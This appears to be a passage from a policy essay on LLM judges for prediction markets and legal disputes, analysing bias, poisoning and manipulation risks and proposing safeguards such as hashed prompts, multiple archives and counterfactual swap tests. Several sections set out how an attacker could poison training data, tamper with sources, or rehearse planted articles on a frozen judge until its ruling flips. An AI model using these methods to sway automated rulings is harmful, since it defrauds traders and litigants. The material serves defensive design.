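Hall's fixed prompt stops anyone from trying different wordings to find a favorable one after the dispute begins, but whoever writes the contract can still do so beforehand.

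Some biases get into models through the people who write or grade training examples. Waldon and colleagues found an example in a public Nvidia dataset where a model offered four words as rhymes for "flung", but only one rhymed. The graders gave the answer three out of four for helpfulness. *Judges Shouldn't Rely on AI for the Ordinary Meaning of Text* (Curl, Henderson and colleagues, 2025) traces ChatGPT's frequent use of "delve" to workers in Nigeria and Kenya, where the word is more common in formal English. Nobody intended these biases, and they would rarely matter, but an insurance claim can depend on how people in one country use one word.

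### Planted, accidental or discovered

A developer could also deliberately shape how a model reads legal texts. In *Corpus Enigmas and Contradictory Linguistics* (2024), which Waldon and colleagues cite, Henderson, Ho and colleagues warn that a model's creator could alter the training data to encode "arbitrary statutory preferences". Curl and colleagues suggest that a developer could train a model to read laws and contracts in favour of Elon Musk's companies, and that outsiders would struggle to detect this.

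They don't report any model trained this way. Their real examples are mostly instructions and filters, such as an instruction to xAI's Grok 3 to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. xAI said that an employee had added the instruction without asking and that the company had reversed it.

The argument is a problem for premise 4 even without an example. A company that wants to win its future lawsuits already knows its own name, so it could teach the model a general preference for itself without knowing what the lawsuits will be about.

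| Origin of the bias | What somebody had to know before the cutoff | Does a cutoff before the use decision exclude it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An attacker planted it for this use | The use, or a good guess at it | Yes, unless the attacker guessed |
| A developer or campaigner planted it to favour a party in general | Who the party is | No |
| Training produced it by accident, and nobody has noticed | Nothing | No |
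| Training produced it by accident, and a trader found it | Nothing | No |

An accidental bias that nobody has noticed makes the judge less accurate, but it doesn't help anyone cheat, because no trader knows which side to buy. A trader who finds the bias can profit from it almost as if they had planted it. The main difference is that an attacker who plants a bias can try to choose its direction.

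An early cutoff may even help a trader who looks for biases in the model. If the election judge had open weights, traders could have downloaded them in November 2025 and studied them for eleven months before the dispute. They would have had only a few days with a model released in the week of the vote.

### Who can price in a bias?

Hall argues in the a16z crypto essay that an imperfect judge is acceptable if it is predictable, because traders can price in its flaws. This is a good answer when everyone knows about the bias.

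Suppose the evidence about the election is evenly split, and the judge has the leaning from the earlier example, so it will rule for the commission's candidate 69% of the time. A share pays $1 if the judge rules for that candidate. If all the traders know about the leaning, the share should cost about 69 cents, and no trader can expect to profit from the leaning.

If only one trader knows, the others will price the share at about 50 cents. The informed trader can expect to gain 19 cents a share, or $190,000 on a million shares, and the traders on the other side can expect to lose the same amount. In practice the gain would be smaller, because heavy buying raises the price. Other traders might think the buyer had news about the election, and would have no particular reason to suspect the judge.

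A bias doesn't have to be secret to have this effect, as long as one side understands it better than the other. Insurers handle thousands of similar claims and could test a model on all of them before naming it in a policy. A policyholder may make one claim in ten years and is unlikely to test the model at all. The premium could reflect the bias only if customers or a rival insurer knew about it.

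The market could offer a reward to anyone who reports a bias, but the reward would have to compete with the $190,000. Publishing test results would do more to close the gap, at least for the biases the tests find.

Traders who have fully priced in a bias might be content with a price of 69 cents for an even dispute, but that price would mislead a journalist who read it as the chance that the candidate had really won.

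Predictability is even less of a defence for a court. Grimmelman and colleagues imagine a rule that always favours the party with the longer name. Everyone could predict its results, and parties could adjust their contracts accordingly, but few people would accept it as a way of deciding cases.

### What testers don't think of

A market can test the judge before naming it, but its testers have to choose the disputes. Suppose a bias affects one dispute in 1,000. If the testers could draw 500 at random from all the disputes that might come up, they would have a 39% chance of including one that showed the bias. They would need about 3,000 for a 95% chance. But they can't sample future disputes at random. They can only test the kinds they think of, and if the bias affects a kind they missed, adding more disputes like the ones they have doesn't help.

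Including such a dispute isn't enough either. If the judge rules for the commission's candidate in an evenly split case, the ruling looks reasonable, and so would the opposite ruling. Testers need something to compare it with. A counterfactual test supplies this by changing one feature of a case that shouldn't affect the result. The best-known version swaps the parties:

1. The testers write out the case with all its evidence.
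2. They make a second version in which the two parties have exchanged names and everything else is the same.
3. They run both versions many times, with the same prompt and settings.
4. They check whether the rulings exchange places too. If candidate A wins 70% of the time in the first version, candidate B should win about 70% of the time in the second.

Nobody has to know the right answer to the case, which makes the test well suited to disputes where people disagree about it.

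Grimmelman and colleagues similarly swapped the names of the spouses, Mark and Jennie, in the divorce case. GPT-4 models avoided a direct answer about 80% of the time with one arrangement and 50% with the other. The article is inconsistent about which arrangement made the models more decisive, so we can tell from the result that the names mattered, but not which spouse they helped.

In an informal test, Curl and colleagues asked OpenAI's o3-mini for existing laws that could inspire one narrowly aimed at large technology companies like OpenAI, and it refused. When they named Anthropic instead, it suggested the European Union's Digital Markets Act. They don't say how often they repeated the requests, and a single refusal could be chance.

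A test involving a market is easy to repeat. By a standard statistical calculation, about 40 runs of each version would usually be enough to detect a difference between 50% and 80%. Detecting a difference between 50% and 55% would take about 1,600 runs of each.

A swap can reveal only a leaning that depends on the feature the testers changed:

| Change to the election case | Leaning it could reveal | Leaning it would miss |
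| --- | --- | --- |
| Exchange the candidates' names | Favouring one candidate | Trusting the commission, which the judge would follow in both versions |
| Replace the country and its commission with invented ones | Treating this country's institutions differently | Trusting every electoral commission |
| Put the other side's evidence first | Favouring whatever comes first | A preference that doesn't depend on order |
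| Reword the question without changing its meaning | Reacting to particular words | A preference that survives every wording |

Some swaps also make the case unrealistic. If a president who has governed for twenty years appears as the challenger, the text contradicts much of what the model learned, and that alone may change the answer. Testers can give both candidates invented names and compare the result with the original, although the model may still recognise the country from the details.

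The operator can also run these tests on the actual dispute, using the real reports available by October 2026. It could give the judge the original and several altered versions, and send the dispute to a human panel if the rulings didn't swap as they should. This would catch some biases that no tester had thought of in January. The contract would have to specify the alterations before betting opened, because otherwise the losing side could accuse the operator of choosing ones that favored the winner.

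## What can an attacker still do once the model is fixed?

A trader who can't change the model's weights may still be able to tamper with what the model reads, search for wordings that sway it, or influence the choice of model after a dispute begins. None of this requires acting before the cutoff, so someone who first notices the opportunity when the contract opens can still try it. The election judge depends on news reports for everything it knows about the vote, so premise 5 (the model's answer depends on its weights alone) is false for it and for any other judge of current events. Swapping the candidates' names can show that a judge favours one of them, but not that a news report in the evidence is false.

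### Tampering with the sources

In November 2025, Polymarket traders were betting on whether Russia would capture the Ukrainian town of Myrnohrad by the middle of the month. The contract relied on an online map of the front line from the Institute for the Study of War (ISW), a Washington think tank. According to 404 Media's *'Unauthorized' Edit to Ukraine's Frontline Maps Point to Polymarket's War Betting*, the map showed a Russian advance just before the bet resolved, and the advance vanished afterwards. ISW's *Statement on ISW Mapping Methodology* (2025) confirms that the map was edited without authorisation and apologises, but doesn't name who did it. Responsible Statecraft points out that the statement doesn't mention gambling either.

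An LLM judge told to follow the map would have made the same mistake even with clean training data. A second source helps only if the judge has to compare it with the first. Polymarket's *Will Russia capture all of Myrnohrad by November 30?*, a contract on the same town with a later deadline, names a second map, but only for use if the first is unavailable. That would not have helped in the earlier case, where the first map was available but wrong.

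A weather contract had the same weakness. In April 2026, a trader bet $119 on Polymarket that the temperature in Paris would pass the equivalent of 64 degrees Fahrenheit, and made a $21,398 profit when the reading from a sensor at Charles de Gaulle Airport suddenly spiked. NPR's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026) cites an analysis that found no such spike at any other nearby station. *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets* (Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim) reports that the French weather service filed a complaint about tampering. When these reports came out, nobody had established who did it or how. Polymarket switched to a sensor at another Paris airport, so the contracts still depended on a single device.

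A single source can also be wrong without any attacker. Hall's essay for a16z crypto describes a contract on when a US government shutdown would end, to be settled by the Office of Personnel Management's website. President Trump signed the funding bill on 12 November, but the office didn't update its website until the 13th, so traders who had correctly bet on the 12th lost.

Hall accepts that someone could plant stories in the sources a judge reads. He expects this to be expensive with major outlets but possible with smaller ones, and recommends diverse, redundant sources. The contract should also require the market to archive those sources, so that anyone can check what the judge read. The market should keep more than one copy of each, because a single copy might preserve a false edit that the publisher removes an hour later, as with the Wikipedia snapshots. If the market had copied the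 Myrnohrad map on three successive days and required all three copies to agree, the false advance would not have settled the bet.

### Subjects that only one side writes about

Adding sources is less useful when they all repeat the same party's claim. In an October 2026 brief, the Global Disinformation Index reported how two models handled subjects where this happens, which are data voids that campaigns like the Pravda network can fill. The index is a non-profit with a stake in the result. Its mission, according to its *Report March 2026*, is to get industry and government to "defund disinformation", and it began the test with the hypothesis that a list of sites to exclude might be a solution.

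Researchers commissioned for the index found claims that Kremlin-aligned sites were promoting and the mainstream press had hardly covered. They turned these into questions for Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large, both of which could search the web. Each model gave 128 answers about contested or false claims.

| Result | Claude Sonnet 5 | Mistral Large |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answers that repeated the claim | 70% | 71% |
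| Share of those that presented it as true | 28% | 48% |
| Share of those that flagged or contradicted it | 60% | 20% |
| Share of all answers that presented it as true | About 20% | About 34% |

The last row, calculated from the first two, is the most relevant to a market. The "Repeated" category includes many careful answers. When asked whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, Claude reported the Russian Defence Ministry's claim but added that every report it had found came from Russian state media and that it could not find independent confirmation. A judge that reasoned like this should decline to rule. Mistral answered the same question eight times, and its answers ranged from finding no evidence of a capture to stating the capture as fact.

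A test with a different choice of questions gave a much lower figure. The British think tank Demos tested five models on 50 claims from a fake human rights organisation founded by Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late leader of the Wagner mercenary group. Nilsson-Julien (2026), in *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet*, reports that 16.6% of the answers repeated the propaganda, while 52% rejected or debunked it. Most of the rest discussed the subject without mentioning that the source was under sanctions. Many of the claims were lurid, such as one about dead soldiers in meat products, and a model can question such a claim without finding a rebuttal, but common sense won't help it work out who holds a village. At least one of the models was also old, as OpenAI says it has retired the model of its own that Demos tested.

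The election judge might face either kind of question. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) notes that US voting rules differ by state and often by county, and can change between elections. There may be few reliable pages on how a particular county handles late ballots, so one interested party could write much of what the judge finds.

When the Global Disinformation Index blocked 191 known propaganda sites in its own test, those sites appeared in the search results for only one of Claude's 34 answers, compared with 30 without the block. But the number of answers that agreed with the claim hardly differed, at 10 in one condition and 13 in the other, though the sample is too small to rule out a benefit. Even with a block, a claim can still reach the judge through an unlisted site. A market would do better to name the sources the judge may read, and to count all reports that rely on one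 ministry's statement as a single source.

### How well do LLM judges do?

LLM judges have been encouragingly accurate on real disputes, but nobody in these studies was trying to fool them. Wen and colleagues tested five models on 259 Polymarket contracts that traders had disputed and token holders had since settled by vote. They gave each model web search and the market's rules, ran it three times on every dispute, and compared its majority answer with the vote. DeepSeek V3.1 agreed with the vote 89.58% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.5 88.03%, and the weakest model, a search version of GPT-4o, 71.43%.

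Wen and colleagues say they instructed the models in the prompt to use only information from before the vote, so a model that ignored the instruction could have found the result online. They don't report how many of the votes ended in "no". If most did, a model that always answered "no" would have scored well too.

The vote that a model is scored against can also be wrong. In one of the best-known disputes, over whether President Zelensky had worn a suit, the token holders voted "no", although the BBC and other outlets described his outfit as one. In this kind of study, a model that sided with the BBC would be scored as wrong.

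The Defiant's *$85M Polymarket Dispute Over Strategy's May Bitcoin Sale* (2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation of these votes. In most disputes, more than half the votes came from the ten largest holders, and in roughly one dispute in five, at least one voter had money on the outcome. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* (2026) points out that token holders do have a reason to vote honestly, because their tokens lose value if people stop trusting the votes. But a model that matched the votes perfectly would also reproduce any ruling bought by voters with a stake in the outcome.

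*Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, by Tarun Kota, uses a better benchmark of 1,189 questions from Kalshi, a regulated US market whose own staff decide the outcomes. Three models received the same evidence, up to ten web pages per question. Individually, they were right 81% to 82% of the time, and a vote weighted by their stated confidence was right 83.43% of the time. Always answering "no" would have been right 59% of the time. Most of these questions were probably easier than questions that end in a dispute, because Kota didn't select for disputes.

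The weighted vote got 91.3% of election questions right, 79.4% of politics questions and 58% of company questions. When all three models agreed with high confidence, which happened on 47% of the questions, they were right 97.87% of the time. That implies an accuracy of only about 70% on the rest, which would probably include questions about a disputed election. Kota recommends sending such cases to people.

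People will also have to settle some cases in which the contract, rather than the facts, is unclear. After the US and Iran announced an interim agreement in June 2026, traders with $345 million at stake couldn't agree on whether it met a contract's requirement of a "permanent" end to hostilities (Dina, 2026, *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree*). Better sources wouldn't have helped, since both sides had read the same announcement.

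Markets might spot such contracts early, though the evidence conflicts. Wen and colleagues had models predict disputes from the contract's rules alone, and the best model was right 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Hall's newsletter, Free Systems, reports more success. Hall's group had a model grade the rules of 10,000 contracts for ten kinds of unclear wording, then trained a program on the grades and records of actual disputes. Given one disputed and one undisputed contract, the program picked the disputed one about three times in four. The most useful signs were a vague question, an unclear choice of entity and no named source. A market could keep contracts with bad grades away from its LLM judge, but an attacker could use the same grades to find the contracts most worth attacking.

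### Trying out wordings on the judge

If the model is frozen and the prompt is public, a trader can rehearse an attack on an exact copy of the judge as often as they like before the real ruling, which someone bribing a committee member can't do. They can add a draft article to the genuine news reports, see how the judge rules, and keep rewriting the draft until the ruling changes. They don't need to spend money on getting the article published or on buying shares until then. The trader therefore knows beforehand whether the attack is likely to succeed, while a poisoner has to act years ahead and hope the poison works.

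If each new wording had a 1% chance of changing the outcome of a close case, and the chances were independent, the trader would have a 95% chance of finding one that worked in 300 tries. Kota cites an experimental resolver from UMA, the token system behind Polymarket's votes, that costs about half a cent per question, so 300 tries would cost about $1.50. The 1% is invented, and the real chance might be close to zero in a clear case, but the trader can choose which contracts to attack.

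This is a real concern because language models are sensitive to wording. Waldon and colleagues and Grimmelmann and colleagues both showed that small changes to Judge Newsom's trampoline question could reverse a model's answer. Nielsen, Swoopes and Glassman also call Newsom's approach in that case brittle in *Law is vulnerable to AI influence; interface design can help*. They add that ordinary chat programs hide the problem by showing one answer at a time, when another attempt might produce a different one.

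Kota's thesis contains stronger evidence that mistaken arguments can sway a model. In a second experiment, each of the three models read the other two models' reasoning and could then change its answer. Accuracy fell to 76%, lower than any of the models achieved alone. On the 1,170 questions where both methods gave a result, the debate got 117 wrong that the independent vote had got right, and corrected 37 that the vote had got wrong. Kota attributes this to confident but mistaken arguments that led other models to abandon correct answers. Those arguments weren't designed to mislead, whereas a trader could search for ones that work on a particular judge, although a planted article might influence that judge less than another judge's opinion would.

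Models differ in how well they resist slanted questions. The Decoder's *How easily can Russian propaganda fool AI models?* describes a 2026 Estonian benchmark that tested 60 models on 75 questions about Russian propaganda, in neutral, biased and manipulative wordings. Anthropic's Claude models ranked first, and Mistral's were in the bottom third. The grader was also a Claude model, which might have biased the scores in Claude's favour, though disinformation experts had validated the grader. A market could use a ranking like this to choose a judge, but a benchmark with fixed questions can't measure how well a model resists an attacker who keeps trying new ones.

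One remedy is for the market to write the prompt before betting opens, publish only its hash, and release the text after the evidence is final. The market should add a long random string to the prompt before hashing, or a trader could hash thousands of likely prompts and look for a match. The crypto newsletter Bankless describes a related design, meant to protect privacy, in which prompts stay encrypted and only secure computing environments can decrypt them during a dispute.

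A secret prompt makes the trader's tests less reliable but still useful. The trader can write a hundred plausible prompts and look for an article that changes the ruling under most of them. If the real prompt resembles the others, the article will probably work on it too. Secrecy also gives whoever wrote the prompt an advantage, because they can still test the exact judge and could trade on the results or sell them.

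### Choosing the judge after the dispute

In the election example, the contract fixes the model in January. In many other cases, nobody has chosen a model when the dispute begins. The insurance policy in *Snell* named none, and Newsom decided which chatbots to ask and how to phrase the question. If a party makes those choices, it can try several set-ups in private and present the one that favours its side. Each set-up may be reasonable, with a respected model and a neutral prompt, and every answer may be genuine.

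Suppose there are ten acceptable set-ups, for example five models with two prompts each, and each has a 20% chance of producing an answer that favours the insurer. If the chances are independent, the chance that none does is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11%. The insurer therefore has about an 89% chance of finding at least one favourable answer, even though any single set-up would probably give an unfavourable one.

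Real models tend to make the same mistakes, so their errors aren't independent. In Kota's experiment, the correlation between two models' errors was between 0.53 and 0.69, where 0 means no relation and 1 means identical errors. The last column below assumes a correlation of 0.6 between any two set-ups, using a beta-binomial statistical model.

| Set-ups tried | Chance of at least one favourable answer, if independent | The same, with a correlation of 0.6 |
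| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 49% | 30% |
| 5 | 67% | 35% |
| 10 | 89% | 40% |
| 20 | 99% | 45% |

Trying ten set-ups doubles the insurer's chances, even when the answers are strongly correlated. Correlation also makes each further attempt less useful, because the twentieth model's answers will mostly match the others.

In the studies of prediction markets, models disagreed enough to give a party room to choose between them. Wen and colleagues' best model ruled correctly in 47 more of the 259 disputes than their worst, so the two must have disagreed in at least 47. In Kota's test, at least one of the three models dissented on 24.4% of the questions about politics. A party may not need a second model, since asking the same one again would sometimes have produced a different ruling. GPT-4o's three runs disagreed in 36% of Wen and colleagues' disputes, though those of Qwen Max,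 the steadiest model, disagreed in only 4%.

A judge can select a favourable answer without acting in bad faith. Nielsen and colleagues cite Liu and Li's study of a court in Shenzhen, which found that judges decided on the outcome first and then prompted a language model to justify it. A judge who rewords a question until the answer seems sensible may be doing something similar without noticing. Nielsen and colleagues expect judges to turn to language models mostly in hard cases, where people are least sure of the answer and the models may be most likely to fail. They want courts to use software that runs many queries, shows the outputs side by side and archives them. If the court published every attempt, the other party could see that the favourable answer was one of ten.

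A rule that fixes the choice before the dispute is safer because it doesn't depend on anyone's honesty about failed attempts. It has to cover more than the model's name, since someone who controls the prompt, the settings, the list of documents or the number of runs can still select among results. The rule could require, for example, that the named version answer the named prompt 101 times and that the majority decide. Arbel and Hoffman's "Choice of Model" clauses could serve this purpose in ordinary contracts if they named an exact version.

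### Fixing early and revealing late

Fixing the model early stops anyone from choosing a more favorable one later, but it also gives attackers time to probe it. If a contract publishes the model, prompt and sources in January for a decision in October, a trader has nine months to study the model that will decide the outcome. Naming the sources early also shows an attacker which websites to approach. Leaving everything open until October prevents rehearsal on the exact set-up, but it lets whoever makes the choice pick a set-up that favors them.

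A market can avoid most of this conflict by committing early to a rule and leaving some details unknown until the evidence can no longer change:

| When | What the market does | What this prevents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The contract opens | Publishes the eligible frozen models, the sources, the number of runs and the hash of the prompt | Choosing a favourable set-up after the dispute begins |
| The days after the vote | Archives every source several times | Settling the bet on a brief false edit |
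| After the last archive copy | Reveals the prompt and draws one model by public lottery | Testing planted articles on the exact judge while there is still time to publish them |
| The ruling | Runs the model and publishes every output | Hiding runs that went the other way |

In the last two steps before the ruling, the market must close the archive first and then reveal the prompt. If it revealed the prompt even a day before closing the archive, a trader could use that day to test wordings and plant the best one in the archive.

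Traders would lose part of what Hall promises them, the chance to inspect the whole mechanism before they bet. A compromise is to publish ten prompts in January and draw one in October along with the model. Traders and attackers could then study all ten, but if an attacker's article worked on three of them, there would be only a 30% chance of drawing one of those three. Publishing the prompts also removes the advantage that the writer of a secret prompt would have.

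None of these steps can correct evidence that was false from the start and stayed false. If the electoral commission publishes invented totals and every permitted source reports them, the archive will preserve them and all the models may treat them as true. The contract can reduce this risk by stating whether "won" means the official result or the consensus of independent observers, as the Venezuelan contract needed to do.

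A dispute about the meaning of a word comes closer to satisfying premise 5. A judge can switch off web search when asking a frozen model what "landscaping" means, so planting a news report would not affect the answer. The answer then depends on the weights, the wording of the question and the randomness of the run. But insurance policies rarely name a model, so there is a greater danger than in a prediction market that someone will choose the model for the answer it gives. A court could address this with a standing rule naming one model version and one form of question for all such cases in a given year. Insurers would then have that year to test the model on their own policies.
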